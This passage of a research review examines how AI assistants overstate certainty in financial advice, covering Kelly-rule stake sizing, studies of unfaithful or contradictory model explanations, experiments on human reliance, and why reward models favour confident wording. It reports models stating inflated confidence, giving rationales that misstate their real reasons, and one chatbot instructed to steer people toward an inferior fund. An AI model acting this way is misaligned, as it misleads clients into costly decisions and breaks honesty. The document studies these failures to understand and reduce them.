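The first premise is narrow, since a client may also want to understand her finances or make up her own mind, but that doesn't defeat the argument. The fourth is plausible enough to grant for now. The third is true of a single case, but nobody can apply it when the assistant writes the explanation. An assistant that writes "certain" whenever it recommends a purchase will also write it when the purchase is a mistake. The argument therefore can't justify building a system that writes this way, even if it can excuse a single explanation in hindsight.

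The second premise is false for many financial decisions. A client who follows a recommendation to buy must still decide how much to buy, and the amount will depend partly on how sure she is.

### A good bet with too large a stake

"Buy" is the right advice for one of the even-odds bets with a 60% chance of winning, and the assistant leaves the size of the stake to the client. Suppose she uses the *Kelly rule*. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) explains that this rule gives the stake that maximizes the long-run growth of the logarithm of wealth when the chance of winning is known.

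If she stakes a fraction *f* of her wealth, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets these factors multiply together, so the rule works with their logarithms, which add up. With a chance *p* of winning, the expected log growth per bet is:

g(f) = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero:

p ÷ (1 + f) = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1

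A client who hears "60%" stakes 2 × 0.60 − 1 = 20% of her wealth. A client who hears "95%" stakes 90%. The bet itself is the same for both, so the true chance of 60% determines how their wealth grows:

g(0.20) = 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = +0.02

g(0.90) = 0.6 × ln 1.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.54

The assistant recommended the right action to both clients, but if each starts with $1,000 and wins six of ten bets, the first ends with $1,223 and the second with less than $5.

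A much smaller overstatement is enough to spoil the bet:

| Stated chance of winning | Stake, % of wealth | Expected log growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 10 | +0.015 |
| 60% (true) | 20 | +0.020 |
| 65% | 30 | +0.015 |
| 70% | 40 | −0.002 |
| 80% | 60 | −0.085 |
| 95% | 90 | −0.536 |

An error of five points costs about the same in either direction, but larger errors cost more when they overstate the probability. A client who hears "50%" doesn't bet and misses a gain of 0.02 per bet, while one who hears "80%" loses 0.08 per bet.

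Few clients size their investments by the Kelly rule, and hardly any investment pays even odds, so this example doesn't describe how investors behave. It shows that a correct action with an overstated chance of success can do serious harm, but not how often it does.

It also assumes that the client cares about steady growth. The larger stake has a higher average return (18% per bet, compared with 4%) because a few lucky people win enormous sums. After ten bets, only about 17% of people who stake 90% of their money each time would have more than they started with, compared with 63% of those who stake 20%. Someone indifferent to risk might accept that, but a client about to retire probably wouldn't.

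The Kelly rule is highly sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities, as Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025) note in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) adds that the rule treats a forecaster's disagreement with the market as a real advantage, and can make positions far too large when the forecaster's estimate is poor.

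The usual remedy is to bet less than the Kelly rule recommends. The trading agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter of the Kelly amount because its probabilities are only estimates. With the same discount, the client who heard "95%" would stake 22.5% of her money instead of 90%, and her expected log growth would be almost exactly the best possible, +0.02. But on a bet that really had a 95% chance, the discount would reduce her expected log growth from 0.49 to 0.18. To discount correctly, she would have to know which of the assistant's 95% figures were accurate.

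### All-or-nothing choices

The defender's best reply is that many choices don't involve choosing an amount. Suppose the client can stake either $100 or nothing, and should take the bet if its chance of winning is above 50%. She takes it and risks the same $100 whether she hears "60%" or "95%", so the overstatement does no harm in that case.

When a yes-or-no choice depends on whether a probability passes some threshold, overstating the probability can't change a correct "yes". If "yes" is the right action, the true probability is already above the threshold, and an overstated one is higher still.

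An overstated probability leads to the wrong choice when the threshold for acting lies between the true probability and the stated one. *JockeyBench* (2026), which tests language models on horse-race betting, has an example. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor backs a horse only if its probability of winning times its odds (the payout per unit staked) is above 1. In one of the benchmark's two set-ups, GLM-5.3-Flash gave the horses it backed an average chance of 16.78%, but only 5.21% of them won. At odds of 10, the threshold is 10%, so a horse with a 16.78% chance would be worth backing, but a bet on a horse with a 5.21% chance loses about half the stake on average.

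The model lost 56% of the money it staked. When the researchers recalculated the results with equal stakes on every bet, it still lost 55%. The problem was therefore that inflated probabilities led the model to accept bets it should have refused, whereas in the even-odds example the problem was the size of the stakes.

All nine models overstated the chances of the horses they bet on, although seven of the nine understated the chances of their top picks overall in that set-up. The betting rule helps to produce this pattern because it selects horses whose estimated chances are high relative to their odds, and many of those estimates are high by mistake. A firm that showed clients only an assistant's most promising "buy" recommendations would apply a similar filter. The assistant could be well calibrated on average and still overstate the chances that the recommendations clients saw would succeed.

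An overstated reason can mislead someone in other decisions even when the recommended action is correct. For example, a fixed-rate mortgage may be right for a client who couldn't afford higher payments on a variable one. If the assistant's reason is that interest rates "will rise", she chooses the right mortgage but may also sell her bonds because of the forecast.

### Reasons that don't support the action

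Evidence on this problem in finance is patchy because few researchers have recorded the action, the reasons and the stated certainty together. Three studies cover parts of the problem.

#### Credit decisions

In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) examined how three small models explained credit classifications on a public German dataset. They annotated each model's explanations for 100 cases, 50 from each class. Depending on the model and the class, 16% to 32% of the explanations contained a factual error, and 52% to 82% contained contradictory reasoning, such as citing a weakness in the application as a reason for a favourable classification.

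Yuan and colleagues' statistics don't support their conclusion that faulty explanations are related to wrong classifications and could therefore serve as a warning to users. Eight of the twelve chi-square values are above 50, the maximum for a test of independence on a two-by-two table with 50 cases. The published p-values match a test of whether four outcomes (right or wrong classification, sound or faulty explanation) are equally common. A model that is nearly always right about one class would produce a significant result on that test even if its explanations had no connection with its accuracy.

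The figures show that correct classifications often came with bad reasons. The reported scores imply that two of the models, Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2, put nearly every applicant in the class that the study calls positive, so they were right about almost all the positive cases. Yet 52% of their explanations for those cases contained contradictory reasoning. But these are very small models, and the study didn't record how certain the explanations sounded.

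#### Stock recommendations

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, classifies the reasoning errors that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity made when they scored Spanish shares. The type closest to overstatement is "Overconfident Summation", turning ambiguous evidence into a precise figure. One system read that a company was "overvalued" and reported a price-to-earnings ratio of 22. Because that ratio is the share price divided by earnings per share, a reader would assume the system had looked up both numbers.

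Two other types look like caution. In one, a system lowered a share's score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty" but had no method for choosing the new number. In the other, a system's output acknowledged an error, but the system kept using the wrong figure. The paper describes a "fluency trap", in which coherent text hides faulty numbers.

These errors weren't apparent from the returns. When the researchers gave the systems a detailed scoring method but didn't correct their work, portfolios based on the scores beat the Spanish share index by an average of 2.24 percentage points a month. The result was statistically significant for only two of the four systems, and the test lasted only ten months. The paper gives no error rates and doesn't link particular errors to particular shares, so readers can't tell how many good picks had bad reasons.

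#### Advice based mainly on one trait

*One Size Fits None* asked four GPT models to build portfolios from 20 products for 1,000 invented clients and to explain "how the client's profile drove your allocation decisions". The researchers then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and measured how much each characteristic contributed to the predictions. For the amount held in shares, stated risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the total contribution for GPT-4o, 68.9% for GPT-5.4 Nano, 55.3% for GPT-5.4 and 53.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

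A rationale that presented age, income and risk tolerance as equal reasons for GPT-4o's share allocation would therefore be misleading. The researchers never compared the rationales with the measured weights, so it is unknown whether the rationales did this. They had two other language models judge the rationales for 100 clients per GPT model on specificity, thoroughness, fit to the client and grounding in market conditions, but a rationale could do well on all four and still give the wrong causes.

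The weights also describe differences across 1,000 clients, so they can't show that the rationale for any one client is false. Risk tolerance also didn't dominate GPT-5.4's use of tax-advantaged accounts, which depended mostly on whether the client was saving for education. A rationale that gave this reason would be largely accurate.

The judges' ratings also did not match how personalized the portfolios were. When GPT-5.4 Nano had to search the web before answering, the judges found its rationale better tailored to the client in 87% of comparisons. Yet its portfolios became less personalized, with the average similarity between different clients' portfolios rising from 0.33 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

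### What self-explanations predict

A model's stated reasons still have some value. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help an observer predict how a model will answer a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation names the factors that affect the model's answers, the second prediction should be better.

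The researchers report the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics, explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5%.

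Part of this gain could come from any sensible explanation of the same answer. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that gave the same answer but belonged to a different family (the families included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5). Across the five model families, average gains ranged from 30% to 36% with the model's own explanation and from 28% to 33% with the substitute. The difference was small but consistent, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some private knowledge of how they decide. Even so, another model's explanation, written without access to the first model's workings, provided most of the gain.

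Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low, and this is the result that bears most directly on overstatement:

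| Stated confidence | Answers that were right | Rise in observers' accuracy with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | 57.3% | 11.9 points |
| Medium | 58.1% | 10.2 points |
| Low | 67.8% | 4.5 points |

Confident answers came with explanations that were better guides to the model's behaviour, but the answers were no more likely to be right. On yes-or-no questions, answers given with "high" confidence were right little more than half the time. A client could therefore learn from an explanation how an assistant decides, but still be badly misled about whether to trust the decision. The figures for high and medium confidence are much more reliable than those for low confidence, which cover only about 2% of the data. The figures also combine models that may use the labels differently.

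### Fluent self-criticism

A model's account of its own mistakes can be persuasive too. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer, aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

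DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical model, mentioning stereotyping in its explanations in 68 of 114 sessions, compared with 51 of 489 for the other five models combined. But without hints, it had the lowest accuracy, 23%, and the highest stated confidence, 88%. Random matching would have got a third right. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with a stated confidence of 67%, and mentioned stereotyping in 18 of 96 sessions.

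DeepSeek V4's self-criticism looks more like that model's habit of expression than a result of its error rate. It made more mistakes than most, but GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 did almost as badly, at 25% and 35%, and mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of 114 and 5 of 113 sessions.

In another version of the test, Lee warned the models that people may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does when writing for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. DeepSeek V4's went from 23% to 18%, a change small enough to be chance, so the warning didn't help it, even though it described the mistake the model was making.

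The study's evidence comes from only three short texts on one topic, and Lee identified self-criticism by counting a word stem. Each session also started afresh, so the models could not learn from their own explanations. The study still gives a client reason for caution after a bad recommendation. If her assistant explains clearly that it relied too much on her stated risk tolerance, the diagnosis may be correct, but it is weak evidence that the next recommendation will be better.

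## How confident explanations change people's decisions

Whether overstated certainty does harm depends on how people respond to it. *Reliance* is how much a person follows a system's recommendations. It is *appropriate* when the person follows the correct recommendations and not the incorrect ones. People can err by accepting incorrect recommendations (over-reliance) or rejecting correct ones (under-reliance), so researchers need to measure both.

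Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use two rates. *Agreement* is the share of the system's right answers that people adopt. *Error recovery* is the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the right one. Together with the system's own accuracy, they determine how often the person ends up right:

person's accuracy = system's accuracy × agreement + (1 − system's accuracy) × error recovery

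If an assistant is right 60% of the time, a client who accepts everything it recommends is also right 60% of the time. If she accepts 90% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, she is right 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74% of the time. But if she accepts only 60% of the right answers and corrects 30% of the wrong ones, she is right 48% of the time, which is worse than if she had accepted everything.

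Reliance is behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. A client may follow an assistant she distrusts because she has no time to look further, or trust it and still leave her money where it is. Her confidence in her final decision is separate from both, and an explanation can raise it without changing the decision.

### The confidence heuristic

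People tend to take an adviser's confidence as a sign of competence. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, credit this *confidence heuristic* to Price and Stone (2004). The heuristic is reasonable if advisers who sound surer are right more often, since a client who can't judge bond markets can still notice when an adviser hesitates. It misleads the client if confidence varies little with accuracy, as it did across the five models that Sun and colleagues tested.

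Niszczota and Abbas warn that people will believe wrong answers that a model delivers confidently. They assume that the heuristic carries over from human advisers to language models, and didn't test it. What they did test is how much weight people give to a model's advice. Participants estimated the monthly payment needed to reach a savings goal, saw the average of 20 answers from GPT-3.5, and could then revise their estimate. The measure is the *weight of advice*:

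weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who first says $200, sees advice of $300 and settles on $265 has given the advice a weight of 0.65. That was the average weight in the study, compared with 0.39 in a meta-analysis of earlier research on advice. People who rated their own financial knowledge as low gave the advice a weight of 0.74, and those who rated it as high gave it 0.59.

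Participants also overestimated the model, expecting it to score 79% on a financial literacy test on which it scored about 66%. Yet those who expected a higher score did not give its advice more weight, so people's opinion of a system's competence can be a poor predictor of how much they will follow its advice.

The savings problem was hypothetical, and the analysis covers 184 people and one old model. The researchers didn't vary how confident the advice sounded. A weight of 0.65 also doesn't show whether people relied on the advice too much, because the right weight depends on how good the advice is.

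### Recommendations with and without reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment by researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington that compared recommendations with and without explanations. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 real entries to a 2024 competition for health equity projects run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. The screeners decided whether each entry was good enough for the next round.

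GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions:

- no help from AI
- GPT-4's recommendation alone, which they call "black box AI"
- the recommendation with a written rationale, which they call "narrative AI"

Screeners who saw a recommendation from GPT-4 were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than those who worked alone. Adding a rationale made no difference when GPT-4 recommended a pass, or when it recommended a fail on an objective criterion, which a screener could settle from the facts. When GPT-4 recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, screeners who also saw a rationale followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

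The rationale therefore influenced screeners most where they were least able to check it. Financial advice contains both claims that clients can check and claims that they can't. A client can look up whether a fund charges 1.2% a year, but not whether it "suits an investor like you".

#### Did the rationales improve decisions?

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a later conference paper (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), analysed 3,002 screening decisions. Screeners made better decisions with AI than without it, but adding a rationale to the AI's recommendation brought no further improvement. Screeners were more likely to agree with the recommendation when the rationale was persuasive and when it was consistent across criteria.

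A 2026 version of the research is less favourable to explanations. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with a narrative did not. The two versions differ on whether explained recommendations are better than no AI at all, but in both, the rationale made people more compliant without improving their decisions.

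The type of error also changed. According to Wright, the rationales made screeners especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including mistaken ones, so they turned down more entries that a panel of experts would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the same research, adds that screeners let through fewer weak entries. An overall accuracy score could hide this trade-off. It matters to an investor because she will probably notice a bad investment she made, but may never learn about a good one she rejected on an assistant's advice.

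The recommendation may have influenced screeners more than the reasons did. Okoone reports that screeners agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time in both AI conditions and 54% of the time when working alone. If those second-hand figures are right, the rationale had little effect on overall agreement and mattered mainly for particular kinds of decision.

Some evidence suggests that closer reading helps. Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who engaged more with a recommendation to fail an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. But screeners may have clicked more because they already doubted the recommendation.

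The experiment varied whether screeners saw a rationale but did not vary how certain it sounded, so the rationale's effect could come from a confident tone, fluent writing or the content of the reasons.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 people up to 16 visual puzzles, each a grid of patterns with one panel missing. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then could revise after seeing an AI system's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text written by a language model or a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the answer. Participants earned more money if they solved more puzzles correctly.

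| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation raised only their confidence, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong AI answers.

Confidence rose by only 0.2 points on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may come from having had longer to think, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and no comparison group took a third look without an explanation. Even a small rise could matter, though, because confident people were harder to correct. Each additional point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer went with 42% lower odds of switching to it when it conflicted with their own.

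The participants also relied too little on the system. The researchers had told them it was right about 76% of the time, yet the participants' final answers were right only 49% of the time. If the system was as accurate on these puzzles, they would have done much better by accepting all its answers.

A larger experiment on classification tasks had similar results. Explanations increased reliance but did not significantly improve accuracy over predictions alone, according to PulseAugur's *LLM narrative explanations don't boost human decision accuracy*, an automated summary of *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). More persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling which predictions were correct.

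#### When explanations help

Explanations did much better in another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, in which 80 people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT. All of them saw answers from ChatGPT-5, and the researchers chose the questions so that 60% of its answers were right. There were 20 people in each group:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement with right answers | Recovery from wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
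|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the model alone, but they still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

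The results most likely differ between the tasks because people can check an argument about a short text against the text itself, while checking why a visual pattern continues in a certain way may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. This fits the argument in Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) that changing the mental effort and benefits of engaging with an explanation can reduce over-reliance. But the experiments used different models as well as different tasks, so the quality of the explanations may also have contributed.

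Expertise may help too. DHInsights describes a study in which adding a language model's explanations to the AI's prediction did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This matters because a physician who recognizes when she may be wrong can better judge when to order another test.

### Experiments with financial advice

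#### Preferring the worse adviser

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 64 people played investors and discussed shares with a language model. Each participant received a short description of an investor, such as a cautious one who wants regular dividends. The model first asked about the investor's preferences. The participant then discussed several companies with it, one at a time, and rated them as investments. A financial expert had scored how well each company matched the investor's preferences, so the researchers could compare participants' rankings with the expert's.

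Some participants compared an "extroverted" version of the adviser, which was outgoing, agreeable and open to new ideas, with a "conscientious" version, which was reserved and careful. They preferred the extroverted adviser, were more satisfied with it and reported more emotional trust in it, although it gave worse advice.

The experiment can't establish that the confidence heuristic caused this preference, because the researchers changed all five traits of a standard personality model at once. People may have liked the extroverted adviser for its warmth rather than its assurance. The participants were also playing a role and had none of their own savings at risk. Still, the finding gives firms good reason not to measure the quality of advice by client satisfaction.

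In the other comparison, between personalized and general advice, the result depended on how accurately the model had identified the investor's preferences. When it got them wrong, its personalized advice had little effect or steered participants towards unsuitable shares.

#### Promoting the better or the worse fund

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), University of Bayreuth economists Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested persuasion with a choice that has a provably right answer. Participants first decided how much to invest in each period, then chose between two providers of funds that track the same index. One provider charged a lower commission on each purchase, and the other charged a lower fee on the final value. For any given investment, one provider was better regardless of how the market performed.

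To see why, suppose that provider A takes $1 from each payment and 6% of the final value, while provider B takes $4 and 2%. For a client who pays in $100 each time, the two funds grow in proportion to:

A: (100 − 1) × 0.94 = 93.06

B: (100 − 4) × 0.98 = 94.08

Market returns multiply both figures by the same factor, so B is better for her whatever the market does. If she pays in $50, the figures are 46.06 and 45.08, and A is better whatever the market does. The choice looks like a trade-off because each provider charges less than the other for one fee. An adviser can therefore argue for the worse fund by citing a true fact about its fees.

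The researchers told a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini to promote a randomly chosen provider. Compared with participants who had no advice, those who used the chatbot were 23.6 percentage points more likely to choose the better fund when it promoted that fund, and 29.3 points less likely when it promoted the worse one. People evidently needed help choosing, but many could not tell good advice from bad.

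Disclosing a conflict of interest didn't protect investors. When the chatbot appeared as the service of a bank that would gain if they chose the promoted fund, it influenced them about as much as the neutral chatbot did.

The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than ordinary participants who acted as advisers and earned a commission for selling a given fund. It raised the share of good choices by 9.9 points more than they did when promoting the better fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. People who reported working as financial advisers were more persuasive than the ordinary participants, but less persuasive than the chatbot.

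It is less clear why the chatbot was more persuasive. It wrote longer messages than the human advisers, but used similar arguments and gave a clear recommendation about as often. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, and these ratings accounted for a considerable part of the difference. But GPT-5 mini also wrote the chatbot's messages, and it may rate its own style more highly. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and did not vary the certainty of the advice separately from the rest of the conversation.

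The experiment shows how much harm bad advice can do when an assistant argues for it well, but not how often assistants promote inferior products without being told to.

#### Human, AI and blended advice

The source of the advice made little difference in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, a study by the Ontario Securities Commission and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company. Canadian adults were asked to divide a hypothetical $20,000 between shares, fixed-income investments and cash. They received a suggested division from a human adviser, an AI tool or a "blended" adviser, meaning a human using an AI tool. For each source, some participants received a sound suggestion and others an unsound one.

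People with the blended adviser followed its suggestion most closely. Their allocations deviated from it 9% less than those in the human group and 6% less than those in the AI group. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the regulator warns that both may be due to chance. There was also no discernible difference between human and AI advice, but this doesn't show that people treat the two alike.

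The first round makes it hard to judge whether people noticed bad advice, because the unsound suggestion put 20% in cash, about what participants chose anyway. As a result, they seemed to follow bad advice more closely than good. About three months later, the researchers ran a second round in which both suggestions had the same share of cash, and added a group that received no suggestion. They conclude that suggestions from all three sources materially affected people's allocations, even when the advice was unsound.

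The Ontario participants received a suggested allocation, while those in Bayreuth could exchange messages with their adviser. That may be why the chatbot outdid humans only in the Bayreuth study. If so, clients need to be more careful with an assistant that can answer their objections than with a printed recommendation.

#### Avoiding explanations

An honest explanation can't help someone who avoids reading it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and could use an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. When their bonus depended on repayment, they wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the system penalized women or non-white borrowers. They avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or left out the borrowers' demographics.

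In another experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when the explanations gave them new information and made their decisions more accurate. Some clients may likewise skip the warnings in an explanation.

### Does stating uncertainty help?

Stated uncertainty helps someone decide which answers to accept only if it separates reliable answers from unreliable ones and she has a better alternative to the unreliable ones. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, giving 80% confidence for 50 answers and 40% for the other 50, and both figures are accurate. A client who accepts every answer would get 40 + 20 = 60 right. If she would be right half the time on her own, she would get 40 + 25 = 65 right by accepting only the 80% answers and using her own judgment for the rest.

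If a user would be right only a quarter of the time on her own, she should accept all of the system's answers, even those with a 40% chance of being right. The stated uncertainty shouldn't change her choice. If the word "probably" leads her to reject such answers, honest wording makes her decisions worse.

Cohen and colleagues tested showing people the AI's probabilities in both of their larger experiments and found that it did not significantly improve accuracy. In one experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each attempted ten difficult visual puzzles. The group without AI got 24.6% right. The four groups that saw the AI's answer, either alone or with an explanation, a heat map or a probability for each option, got between 53.5% and 60.5% right. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences between the four AI groups were small enough to be due to chance.

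The probabilities may have changed how people relied on the AI. Participants who saw them corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers, while those who saw a language model's explanation corrected 16.2%. The probability group also accepted fewer right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. Both differences fit the idea that probabilities make people more cautious and explanations make them more likely to accept the AI's answers, but neither was statistically significant. The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, and one system's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

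On the LSAT questions, people who saw probabilities answered 47.0% correctly, about the same as those who saw only the model's answer. They rejected or overlooked 45% of the model's right answers and would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Participants seem not to have made full use of the probabilities. For the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that accepted the AI's answer when it gave its top option a clearly higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. The rule would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. It would have increased acceptance of the AI's right answers from 75.8% to 95.0% but reduced correction of its wrong ones from 37.5% to 31.2%, so all of the gain would have come from less under-reliance. The researchers devised the rule after the experiment, so it needs to be tested on new people and puzzles.

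These results are weak evidence against stating uncertainty honestly, because the probabilities shown in the experiments may not have matched how often the AI was right. The researchers chose questions so that the AI got 40% of them wrong. If it is usually right more than 60% of the time, probabilities that match its usual accuracy will be too high for these questions. Sun and colleagues' finding that seeing a model's confidence made people more overconfident has the same problem, because those models were overconfident.

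People may also like displayed probabilities without benefiting from them. In the puzzle experiment, participants rated the probabilities clearer than the explanations. They also gave the probabilities the highest average score for trust, 4.54 out of 5, although the difference in trust was not significant. On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations had the highest average scores for trust and understanding.

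A hedge may be more useful if it includes the reason for the doubt. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes work on explaining the sources of a model's uncertainty in automated fact-checking. In financial advice, a client who reads "Probably five years, but the fund's brochure and its prospectus give different dates" knows which documents to compare, while one who reads only "70% likely" has to guess what could go wrong. Including the reason makes the advice easier to check. Easier checking is also the most likely reason that explanations helped with the LSAT questions.

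Whether people choose the right answer is also a narrow measure of how stated uncertainty affects decisions. Participants in the puzzle and LSAT experiments could only pick an option, and those in Bayreuth had decided how much to invest before they received advice. None of these experiments could show whether people stake less when the stated probability is lower. A test of this would need to keep the recommendation the same, vary only the stated certainty, and record how much people invest.

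## Why models overstate certainty and what reduces it

Language models seem to overstate their certainty largely because of *post-training*, in which developers adjust a model to follow instructions and give useful answers. This follows *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards high-scoring outputs.

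Pretraining produces false statements. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out if the training text hardly mentions it. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This doesn't explain the confident tone, though, because a model could say that it was guessing.

### Grading that rewards guessing

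Most tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that abstaining is therefore never the best response under such grading. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. In the tenth, a language model scores responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions it may still score "I don't know" below an answer containing false details.

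The arithmetic explains guessing better than it explains overstated certainty. If a grader accepts both "five years" and "probably five years", both answers earn the same point, so the model gains nothing by sounding either sure or unsure. Such grading doesn't correct whatever confidence the model has learned elsewhere.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong grading as the reward. They used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but when the researchers asked the model for its confidence, it had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would get the same figures.

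On HotpotQA, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but only because the model was right more often. On six other sets of questions, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. This is good evidence that rewards based only on whether an answer is right don't reduce overconfidence, and some evidence that they make it worse.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in each test question, to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model with a chance *p* of being right can then expect:

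p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model's probability of being correct, *p*, is greater than the threshold, *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and abstaining scores zero. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, but one that is 60% sure should abstain, because its expected score is −0.6. The proposal is to add this rule to the main benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

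Developers can also reward models for abstaining during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The size of the reward determines how much accuracy the model loses. Neither approach affects how the model words the answers it does give.

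### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Open-ended advice has no answer key, so developers often train language models to give it using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores, the language model will learn to sound confident.

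Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models by attaching random confidence scores to identical responses. The reward models consistently rated the copy with a high confidence score (7 to 10) above the copy with a low one (0 to 3), whether the response was good or bad. The researchers also compared two language models before and after training with reward models. The language models' stated confidence varied widely before this training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

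Reward models also penalize hedges in ordinary language. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) argue that a good reward model should rank direct right answers first, followed by hedged right, hedged wrong and direct wrong answers. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers and tested five reward models, including the top model on a major benchmark. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the right answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average.

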